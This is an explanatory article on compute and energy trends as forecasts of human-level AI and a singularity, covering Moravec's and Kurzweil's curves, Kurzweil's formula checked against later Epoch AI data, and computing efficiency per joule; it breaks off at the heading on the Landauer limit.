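# Compute and energy curves as a law of intelligence growth, and whether they point to a singularity

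## What does the claimed law say?

Since the 1970s, some computer scientists and futurists have argued that computing power grows along a regular curve, and that extending the curve shows roughly when machines will match and then surpass human intelligence. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, first wrote up a version in 1974, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). The inventor Ray Kurzweil later broadened it into a theory of all technological progress, which he called *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed looser versions since 2025.

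"Law" here means a regularity that someone has found in past data and expects to continue. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is another example. No principle of physics requires either law to keep holding.

### The argument in five steps

Its defenders differ over numbers and emphasis, but the full argument runs like this:

1. The computing that a dollar buys, or that a joule of energy pays for, has followed one lasting trend through several changes of technology, and will go on following it.
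2. The human brain has a place on the same scale: its work equals some number of operations per second.
3. What machines can do follows from how much computing they have.
4. The growth feeds on itself, because better computers help to design the next ones and attract more money.
5. So a forecaster can read a date off the curve, either for human-level AI (machines that can do the intellectual work people do) or for a "singularity".

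Predicting a date for human-level AI requires only the trend, the brain's place on the scale and the link from computing to ability. Moravec (1998) used only these three in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He put the brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second, an older measure of computer speed), extended the fall in the cost of computing, and concluded that cheap machines of that power would arrive in the 2020s. The feedback in step 4 is Kurzweil's reason for expecting the trend to last and even to steepen. It also extends the argument from machines that equal people to machines that rapidly surpass them.

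### What the curve measures

Compute is the amount of calculation done or available, counted in operations. The usual unit today is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part. FLOP/s is how many FLOPs a machine does each second.

Most of the famous charts plot price-performance, the operations per second that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) calculates this for GPUs, the graphics chips that run much of modern AI, by dividing each chip's FLOP/s by its price in 2024 dollars. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar spent on the newer chip buys about 37 times as much computing.

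Our World in Data counts only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or buildings. It also holds arithmetic precision fixed, although AI developers usually train their models at lower precision, which is faster. The measure excludes software improvements as well. If a programmer finds a way to get the same result with a tenth of the operations, the user gains as much as from a chip at a tenth of the price, but the curve does not move.

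Price-performance alone doesn't determine how large a computer someone will build, because that also depends on the budget. Moravec noted that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected their successors to pass it within a decade. His date in the 2020s was for a machine costing about $1,000, because he thought nobody would tie up a rare supercomputer to do what any person can do. The same brain estimate and the same trend can therefore give dates decades apart, depending on the budget assumed.

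The difference between running a mind and training one matters more now than it did when Moravec drew his chart. His brain figure is the speed a computer needs to run a mind that already exists, whereas training compute is the total number of operations developers use to make an AI model before anyone uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that training took 10²³ operations. One computer running at Moravec's brain speed, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, would need about 32 years, and some 400 of them, working together without loss, would need a month. So when a brain-speed computer becomes affordable, a trained mind would be cheap to run, provided that someone has managed to train it. Moravec allowed for this by imagining factory supercomputers, with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer, that would do the learning once so that the makers could copy the result into any number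 of robots.

### Reading a logarithmic chart

On ordinary graph paper, a quantity that grows a millionfold stays near the bottom of the page for most of its history and then rises steeply at the end. The forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. Each major division on the vertical axis of Moravec's chart is a thousandfold increase. A straight line on such a chart means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. If the line bends upward, the doublings are coming faster, and if it bends downward, they are slowing. The brain estimate is a horizontal line, and the forecast date is where the growth line crosses it.

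Suppose $1,000 buys 10¹² operations per second today and a brain needs 10¹⁶ (again, invented figures). The gap is a factor of 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. If price-performance doubles every 18 months, the lines cross in 20 years. If it doubles every 30 months, they cross in 33. If the brain estimate is a thousand times too low, closing the gap takes ten more doublings, or another 15 years at the faster pace.

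This is why defenders of the method can accept very rough estimates of the brain's computing power. Even a huge error there moves the date by only a decade or two, as long as growth stays exponential. The same relationship means that adding one year to the doubling time shifts the forecast date nearly as much as a thousandfold error about the brain.

### Four shapes of growth

It is hard to tell from a short stretch whether the line is straight. The table shows four made-up quantities over time, each of which starts at 1 and reaches 2 after five years. The second column gives the rule for each quantity, where X is its current size.

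| Shape | Growth is proportional to | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | X | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Double exponential | X × log 2X | 1 | 2 | 5.6 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Hyperbolic | X² | 1 | 2 | 10 | infinite | none | none |
| Logistic, ceiling of 10 | X × (10 − X) | 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

For the first five years the four curves stay within a tenth of one another, so slightly noisy data could fit any of them. After that they diverge. The exponential keeps doubling every five years. The double exponential doubles once in the first five years, twice in the next five, then four times, then eight. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but the curve is finite at every date.

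Each doubling of the hyperbola takes half as long as the one before. The first takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Continued forever, these intervals add up to exactly ten years, so the curve doubles infinitely many times before year ten, and at year ten the formula is undefined. The logistic curve looks exponential while it is far below its ceiling, then slows as it approaches that ceiling.

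Kurzweil claims double-exponential growth, which he derives in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He first assumes that the power of computers is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers. These assumptions give plain exponential growth. If the resources that society devotes to computing also grow exponentially, knowledge grows as a double exponential. Kurzweil also considers knowledge that grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself greater than one, as in the hyperbolic row of the table, and finds that it becomes infinite at a fixed date. He sets that case aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

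Past human population growth is a real example of hyperbolic growth. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to one to two thousand years of population data and found that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The formula had matched the past well, but population began to diverge from it around 1970, as Sandberg noted in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009).

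### What "singularity" and "transformative" mean

In the strict sense, a singularity is an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, as the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). The hyperbola has one in year ten. Hutter added that the laws of physics probably rule out such a singularity.

Hardly anyone forecasts infinite progress. Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature, including accelerating change, an explosion of machine intelligence and a horizon past which prediction fails. Sandberg also listed infinite progress, but noted that few people, if any, find it plausible. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly reports that researchers who now use equations with a singularity in them typically expect reality to depart from the curve before the critical date.

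In the loose sense, which Kurzweil intends, a singularity is change too fast and too deep for people to follow. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls the word a metaphor and says he does not expect rates of change to become infinite, though he still puts the event at around 2045. Altman uses the word even more loosely in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where the singularity arrives "bit by bit" along one smooth curve.

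So pointing out that nothing physical grows to infinity does not refute Kurzweil. But if the singularity is only a metaphor, the curve no longer supplies its date. A hyperbola gives a date because its formula breaks down in a particular year. An exponential has no such year and no bend or "knee", since on ordinary graph paper it looks flat behind and steep ahead from any point. A double exponential's growth rate keeps rising, but its formula never breaks down either. A date like 2045 must therefore come from a threshold that the forecaster picks, such as some multiple of human brainpower, and the forecast is only as good as the case for that threshold.

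Much of the recent discussion avoids the word and asks about transformative AI instead. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects on the world, which no chart of computing measures. A machine that equaled a person on every test might not qualify if it were too expensive to use, while a narrower system might qualify by transforming the economy. The definition is also less precise than it looks. Muehlhauser (2019) reports in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises the objection that nobody has specified what a change "comparable to the industrial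 revolution" would involve.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The claimed law can refer to either a weak or a strong thesis. The weak thesis is that compute is an important input to AI, and that more of it lets researchers build systems they could not build before. Someone can accept this without predicting a date, since ideas, data and money might run ahead of the hardware or lag behind it. The strong thesis is that compute determines the date, because everything else either arrives in step with the hardware or makes little difference.

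Moravec came close to the strong thesis in 1998, when he wrote that AI tends to improve at the rate that researchers get faster machines. Kurzweil holds it more openly. In 2024 he judged that the world had "kept on schedule", although in the same pages he also credited new algorithms and large amounts of data for AI's recent breakthroughs. Altman's *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, is nearer to the weak thesis. It relates a model's intelligence to the logarithm of the resources put into it, including data as well as compute, and gives no point at which the curve reaches the level of the brain.

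Anyone who holds the strong thesis also has to specify whose compute matters. The economist Robin Hanson raised this issue in an exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He observed that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, the field could speed up by dismissing most of its researchers and giving supercomputers to the few who remained. If progress depends on the largest machine any researcher can get, a different curve applies, and it crosses the brain line in a different year.

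The argument has had critics from the start. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, held in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to a history of evolutionary turning points in which Kurzweil saw acceleration. Hutter takes the singularity seriously but warns that Kurzweil's plots may partly reflect how the data were selected. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a record of fast growth is not enough, and that defenders must also give reasons to expect the growth to continue through the many further orders of magnitude that a singularity requires.

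## How was the computing curve drawn, and has computing followed it?

Moravec became interested in raw computing power in the early 1970s, when he was writing programs that judged distance by comparing camera images. His laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to run them in real time. Seeing depth is only a small part of what a nervous system does, so he concluded that AI needed vastly more speed and memory. McCarthy thought the field lacked theory instead, and Moravec recalled him joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

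Neither man could settle the matter by experiment, because nobody had a program that needed only a faster computer to think. But Moravec could study how soon computers would reach the necessary speed. In 1974 he charted the price of a transistor, which had fallen a hundredfold each decade, from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second, a million times the speed of the computers that AI researchers then used.

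### The chart of 150 computers

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) used a much fuller record than before, plotting the computing power per dollar of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators improved on hand calculation about a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, doubling every four years. Electronic computers then brought a millionfold gain by 1980, doubling every two years. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s. The points therefore bend upward on his logarithmic chart, and he called the growth faster than exponential.

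Moravec credited competition and better tools. Workstations replaced chip designers' drafting boards, and the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to less than nine months during the 1980s. He answered engineers who expected the trend to end by pointing to the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometers. Experts warned in print that heat, stray atoms and random variation would soon stop those details from shrinking further, but manufacturers solved the problems and progress sped up. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, Moravec expected the industry to overcome the limits again, probably with components that exploit the wave behavior of electrons. He was right that chips would keep improving, but those components never displaced the silicon transistor.

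Other researchers have since measured the same trend. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, compares four of these measurements. In three of them, instructions per second per dollar have grown tenfold every five to six years since the 1940s, doubling every 18 to 20 months. Two of the three rely heavily on Moravec's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The third, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, uses a separate collection of prices. When they counted floating-point operations instead, a tenfold gain took 7.7 years.

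The evidence for a steadily shrinking doubling time is weaker. The economist William Nordhaus, working largely from Moravec's list of machines, found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, followed by about 80% a year from 1980. Sandberg and Bostrom also found a slowdown, in the 1970s and 1980s, before growth picked up again. Some of the acceleration at the end of Moravec's chart may therefore have been a recovery from a slow period. The trend before the 1940s is also uncertain. One data set shows a tenfold gain every 20 years, while Nordhaus finds that computing became slightly more expensive.

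### The dates that Moravec drew from it

Moravec later listed his own forecasts, which moved several decades into the future as he revised them. The table gives only the targets, not how he arrived at the changing figures for the brain.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine and budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, in an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
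| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories receive | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | The 2020s |

Moravec's forecast slipped by more than 40 years, mostly because the budget he assumed shrank. Between the first forecast and the last, it fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, while the computing power required rose a hundredfold. Together these changes require computing to become roughly 300 million times cheaper, which means about 28 more doublings of computing per dollar. At the hundredfold fall in cost per decade that Moravec had found in 1974, that takes 42 years. The cost trend held up well, but he was wrong about how much anyone would pay for a thinking machine. His first two forecasts depended on huge public projects that never happened.

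The 1998 forecast also left room for slower growth. Personal computers costing a few thousand dollars delivered a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, so $1,000 bought perhaps 30 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS for $1,000 takes about 22 more doublings. If computing had kept doubling every year, it would have reached that level in 2019. Doubling every 16 months gives 2026, and doubling every 18 months still gives 2029 or 2030.

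Hardware has reached roughly the level Moravec forecast, and on time, if we allow for differences in how performance and price are measured. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online essay, lists the performance of several chips on sale in 2023 relative to their price. For each $1,000, Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, gave 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a $1,600 graphics card for gamers gave about 5 × 10¹³. These figures count very simple operations on 8-bit numbers at the chip's theoretical peak, whereas a MIPS rating describes a general-purpose machine that can run any program. The prices also leave out the rest of the computer.

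### The long stall

The chart tracks what a fixed sum buys, which can differ greatly from what researchers have. From 1960 to 1990 general computing power grew about 100,000-fold, but the typical AI program still ran at around 1 MIPS, as it had at the start. Moravec went through the machines one by one:

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
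| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Budgets fell as fast as prices did. The launch of Sputnik had frightened the US government into supporting AI, but military funding declined sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then many more research groups were sharing it. Researchers also liked having a machine to themselves after years of queuing for a shared one. Moravec also blamed habit and a lingering belief, shared by McCarthy, that the early computers should have been powerful enough.

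The stall ended when a 1-MIPS machine became so cheap that nobody had reason to buy anything cheaper. From 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs that could read print, transcribe speech or steer a car across the country appeared in the same years. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP settled an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

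Computer chess is something like a control group, because chess programmers never lost access to big machines. A series of computer companies lent them their fastest hardware for the publicity. Chess programs rose from a beginner's rating in 1956 to the world champion's level in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining 200 million positions a second. Moravec attributed the rise to a few good ideas, stored games, better scoring and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

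The comparison gives Moravec some support against McCarthy. But chess programs benefit unusually from fast search, so their steady progress does not prove that more MIPS would have made machine translation work in 1965. Also, as computers got faster after 1990, programs that learned from examples were replacing hand-written rules. Moravec replied that learning becomes feasible only at around 100 MIPS, so faster hardware made the better method practical.

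The stall matters for forecasting, whichever man was right about ideas. Anyone who had correctly extended the price curve from 1960 to 1990 and used it to predict AI's computing power would have been wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

### Kurzweil's formula

Kurzweil extended the curve further back in time and gave it an equation. In 2001 he plotted 49 machines, from the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census to computers built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each of these five technologies follows an S-shaped curve, and the combined trend continues because a new technology takes over as progress in the old one slows. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow as the sixth technology.

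Because the trend isn't tied to any one device, it could outlast Moore's law. Kurzweil also found that the trend was speeding up, with price-performance doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Ilkka Tuomi, who studied the history of Moore's law, disputed that the data show this acceleration.

The fit itself appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*:

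S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 1900 the inner exponent is zero, so S is 10^(6 − 11), or one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 it is 10^(20.4 − 11), or about 2.5 billion per second. The term before the −11 grows by a factor of 3.4 each century (20.40 divided by 6.00), so the power of ten rises by more each year, whereas in an ordinary exponential it would rise by the same amount every year.

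For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is 4.505, and six times that minus 11 is 16.03. So $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, which is Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain. The same steps give the other rows below. The last column comes from the slope of the curve in each year.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's milestone | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
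| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | One brain for $1,000 | 0.9 years |
| 2037 | 10²¹ | One brain for one cent | 0.8 years |
| 2049 | 10²⁶ | All human brains for $1,000 | 0.7 years |

The 2037 milestone is 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one cent. Since $1,000 is 100,000 cents, that equals 10²¹ calculations per second for $1,000. For the 2049 milestone, he multiplied the brain figure by ten billion people.

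The formula reproduces the pace he reported for the early computers, with an average doubling time of 2.8 years from 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years from 1950 to 1966. But he fitted its three constants to twentieth-century machines, and every milestone lies outside that century. Each date also depends on faster doublings than any in the data. If computing had kept the formula's pace for the year 2000, a doubling every 1.2 years, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2066 instead of 2049.

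### How he reached 2045

None of the three milestones falls in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for that date from the main text of Kurzweil's 2005 book. The argument starts with the early 2030s, when $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That spending is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living human brains together.

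Kurzweil did not call this the singularity, because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. The same yearly spending would then add a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which he considered profound enough.

AI Impacts objects that the argument gives no reason for setting the threshold at a billion. A world that adds as much computing every year as all human brains provide might already be in upheaval, which would put the date in the early 2030s. The argument also compares one year's production of machines with all existing brains, but this is a smaller fault because machines last only a few years.

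The figures in the main text do not match the appendix either. For $1,000, the formula gives about 10¹⁹ in the early 2030s, a hundred times the text's figure, but only 2.4 × 10²⁴ in 2045, about a fortieth of what the text requires. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in 12 to 15 years would require a doubling every five or six months, faster than the formula gives for any year before 2049. So the 2045 date comes from a rounded projection and a threshold that Kurzweil chose, not from the formula. Moving the date two or three years either way would make little difference to his larger claim.

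### The formula against later data

For the first years after its publication, the formula did reasonably well. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended one of the data sets in the AI Impacts comparison to 2014. In that data set, price-performance rose by 14.2 orders of magnitude between 1940 and 2014, compared with 14.4 under the formula. From 2000 to 2014 it rose by about 3.5 orders of magnitude, and the formula's figure of 3.8 was too high by about a factor of two.

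In 2024 Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as when his 2005 book came out. His chart ends in 2023, and that much growth over 18 years means a doubling every sixteen months, which is the rate he gives. The formula gives growth of about 220,000 times over the same period, or a doubling every twelve months, so computing was a factor of 20 behind. By 2023 it had grown only as much since 2005 as the formula gives for the start of 2019, which put it four years behind.

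The table sets the formula beside four measurements, each made in a different way.

| Source and measure | Period | Measured doubling time | Formula's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, computing power per dollar | Late 1990s | 12 months | 15 months |
| Kurzweil, best machine available | 2005–2023 | 16 months | 12 months |
| AI Impacts, hardware near the top of the range | About 2011–2017 | 44 months | 12 months |
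| Epoch AI, average AI chip bought | 2023–2025 | 20 months | 11 months |

The third row comes from a slow stretch when, AI Impacts found, a tenfold gain took about 12 years. At that rate, the gain over six years is roughly threefold, while the formula gives sixtyfold. If the best machines on Kurzweil's chart had slowed as much, these few years would account for nearly all of the factor of 20.

The most recent figure comes from Epoch AI, which divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter, across 24 kinds of chip, by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). The formula gives a doubling time of about 0.9 years for the same period, well below the interval. Kurzweil's own figure of sixteen months, or about 1.3 years, is just below it.

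Three differences in measurement affect the comparison:

- *Best or average.* Kurzweil plots the best price-performance that anyone has achieved, while Epoch averages over everything sold, so that Nvidia's popular and expensive chips dominate. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the average for late 2025, though Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturers, and an outside buyer would pay more.
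- *Number precision.* Epoch multiplies the operations of each chip by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic earns no credit. In a plain count of operations, the same switch doubles the H100's score.
- *Inflation.* Both use constant dollars, of 2023 for Kurzweil and of late 2025 for Epoch. This matters least. Without the adjustment Epoch's growth rate falls only from 49% to 45% a year.

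The first two differences could make Epoch's number lower than one calculated in Kurzweil's way. They can't explain the gap between the formula and his own 11,200, because he chose the measure himself in that case.

Epoch's window is also short, and growth within it was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. The later growth alone would nearly match the formula, but a longer comparison suggests that the average for the whole window is more representative. Performance per dollar rose 37-fold from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300 in 2025, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

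The level of computing is also below the curve. The formula gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023, but the best 2023 figure in the list of chips is 1.3 × 10¹⁴, about 80 times lower. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that his figures from 2000 onward assume the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. That assumption doesn't explain the gap, because the 1.3 × 10¹⁴ figure already counts simple calculations of this kind, the 8-bit operations of an H100. Nor does it explain the shortfall in growth since 2005, because it applies to both the start and the end of that period.

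### Did the curve keep its schedule?

Kurzweil maintains that computing has followed the curve, and part of his case is strong. In 2001 he predicted that exponential growth in price-performance would continue for decades, and it has continued for more than two. A gain of 11,200 times in 18 years is enormous by the standards of any other industry. A forecaster who believed the 1996 warnings that progress in chips would fade within about ten years would have been much further from the truth than someone who used the formula. Kurzweil can also point out that AI systems passed bar exams and wrote computer code sooner than many experts expected, and he has not had to move his date of 2029 for a machine that converses like a person.

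His 2024 book, however, describes the price-performance trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which implies a constant doubling time. In 2001 and 2005 he had stressed that the line curves upward, and the later milestones depend on that curve. If $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2023 and the amount doubles every sixteen months, it reaches 10¹⁶ in 2031 and 10²⁶ in about 2076. With Epoch's doubling time of 1.7 years, the dates are 2034 and 2090. The first milestone would therefore arrive about a decade later than he predicted, and the last 27 to 41 years later.

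Higher spending may make up some of the difference, since Kurzweil's argument for 2045 concerns the total amount of computing produced. Epoch's sales data allow a rough check. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, at an average of 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. A year of sales at that rate adds about 4 × 10²² operations per second, counted in 8-bit operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the quantity sold has recently been growing 2.5 times a year. At that pace, annual sales would reach Kurzweil's 10²⁶ operations per second in about 2034, close to his estimate of the early 2030s.

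With price-performance growing by only 49% a year, yearly spending on AI chips would have to rise about eightyfold to nearly $20 trillion, well over half of current US economic output. Kurzweil assumed $1 trillion would be enough because he expected the chips to improve much faster.

### The computing that goes into AI models

AI had much less computing than the price curve suggested during the long stall, but it has had much more in recent years. In figures updated on November 5, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. "Frontier" here means the five largest models at any time, by training compute. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year. In the 1.7 years that chips take to double in performance per dollar, the computing in a frontier training run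 grows about fifteenfold.

Higher spending explains more than three quarters of this growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper computing explains the rest. The cost of a frontier training run has risen by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49 from better price-performance gives 5.2, very near the observed growth.

Part of the extra money pays for longer runs, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. In a separate analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.5 times a year, the number of chips 1.7 times and the speed of each chip 1.4 times. A faster chip may also cost more, so it doesn't necessarily make computing cheaper. Dividing the 3.5-fold yearly growth in spending by the 1.5-fold growth in training time leaves a factor of about 2.3 for spending per day of training. Fivefold yearly growth in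 computing therefore breaks down, very roughly, into 1.5 from cheaper computing, 2.3 from a larger budget per day and 1.5 from longer runs. These estimates cover somewhat different years, and the shares would change with the period.

The pattern predates 2020. Epoch AI lists AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI in 2012, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶. That is a billionfold increase in less than 13 years. Over the same period, price-performance improved by a factor of roughly 200 to 800, depending on whether one uses Epoch's doubling time or Kurzweil's. Developers achieved the rest of the increase, a factor of more than a million, by spending more and training for longer.

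A curve that depends on budgets can bend when budgets change, as it did in the 1960s, and two of the recent sources of growth have foreseeable limits. Training runs have been getting longer, but a very long run commits a developer to chips and methods that competitors will improve on before it finishes. If runs stop getting longer for this reason, Epoch AI estimates that growth in training compute could slow after 2027, unless developers use more chips to compensate.

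The leading laboratories' computing has also been growing faster than the world's supply of AI computing, which can continue only while others hold much of that supply. Once the laboratories hold most of it, their growth will depend on total production. Epoch AI argues that speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes, because investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

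The record of training compute is also less reliable than the record of chip prices. Developers usually keep their figures secret, so Epoch estimates them from outside, assuming that its estimates are not consistently too high or too low. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many of them far less. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders generally overestimate the computing used to train Claude. If the largest training run had grown fivefold each year since Grok 4, it would have reached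 about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that date, at least fifty times what any of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP used.

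## What does energy add to the claim?

Buyers pay for a chip once, but they pay for its electricity as long as it runs. Some versions of the argument therefore use joules where Moravec and Kurzweil used dollars. These versions tend to merge three claims: that computers keep doing more computations per joule, that the energy an organism or a civilization uses measures how complex it is, and that giving AI more electricity makes it more intelligent. These claims are independent. Computers could become a thousand times more efficient while the world's energy use fell, and a country could double the power going to its data centers and use all of it for streaming video.

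### Computations per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's operations per joule equal its FLOP/s divided by its power in watts. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) measures the efficiency of computers from the ENIAC of 1946 to the machines of 2009, dividing the computations each could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, a trend that others named Koomey's law. The trend held through the change from vacuum tubes to transistors. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era and jumped around 1960, when new transistor machines and old tube machines sold at the same time differed in efficiency by a factor of about a hundred.

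Efficiency and speed rose together because smaller transistors are faster and cheaper and use less power. In MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011), Koomey called the trend a basic feature of any information technology that switches with electrons. Because they share this cause, the energy curve adds little independent support to the price curve. The data also overlap, since Koomey and colleagues took their performance figures mainly from Nordhaus, and so indirectly from Moravec's list.

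Koomey and colleagues expected the improvement to continue. The physicist Richard Feynman had estimated in 1985 that electronic computers could become 10¹¹ times more efficient, and they calculated that the industry had used up only a factor of 40,000. But the pace had already dropped despite the remaining room for improvement. According to the trade magazine Electronic Design, efficiency at full load has doubled only about every 2.6 years since around 2000, because shrinking the standard silicon circuits, called CMOS, no longer saved as much power. The slowdown reduced the gain per decade from a hundredfold to sixteenfold.

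Supercomputers show a similar pace. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, report that the most efficient machine on the Green500 ranking went from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. Laptop efficiency in typical use rose faster between 2008 and 2016, doubling every 1.7 years, because laptops began switching off idle parts. AI chips in a busy data center gain little from that.

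Epoch AI's estimates of how long AI chips take to double in energy efficiency range from about two to three years. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives two years, and *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives both 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which cannot both be right, since a doubling every 2.7 years is only 29% a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which implies a doubling every 2.5 years.

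| Hardware | Doubling time of operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Computers at full load, 1946–2009 | 1.57 years |
| Processors at full load, after 2000 | about 2.6 years |
| Most efficient supercomputer, 2013–2023 | about 2.6 years |
| AI chips, range of Epoch AI's figures | 2 to 3 years |

Some of the recent gain in energy efficiency came from chips handling shorter numbers. That gain will not recur, because the common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left to shorten them. Epoch AI finds that the watts used per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because efficiency and price-performance have improved at about the same rate. A forecaster who plots progress per joule instead of per dollar is therefore mostly showing the same progress in different units.

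### The Landauer limit

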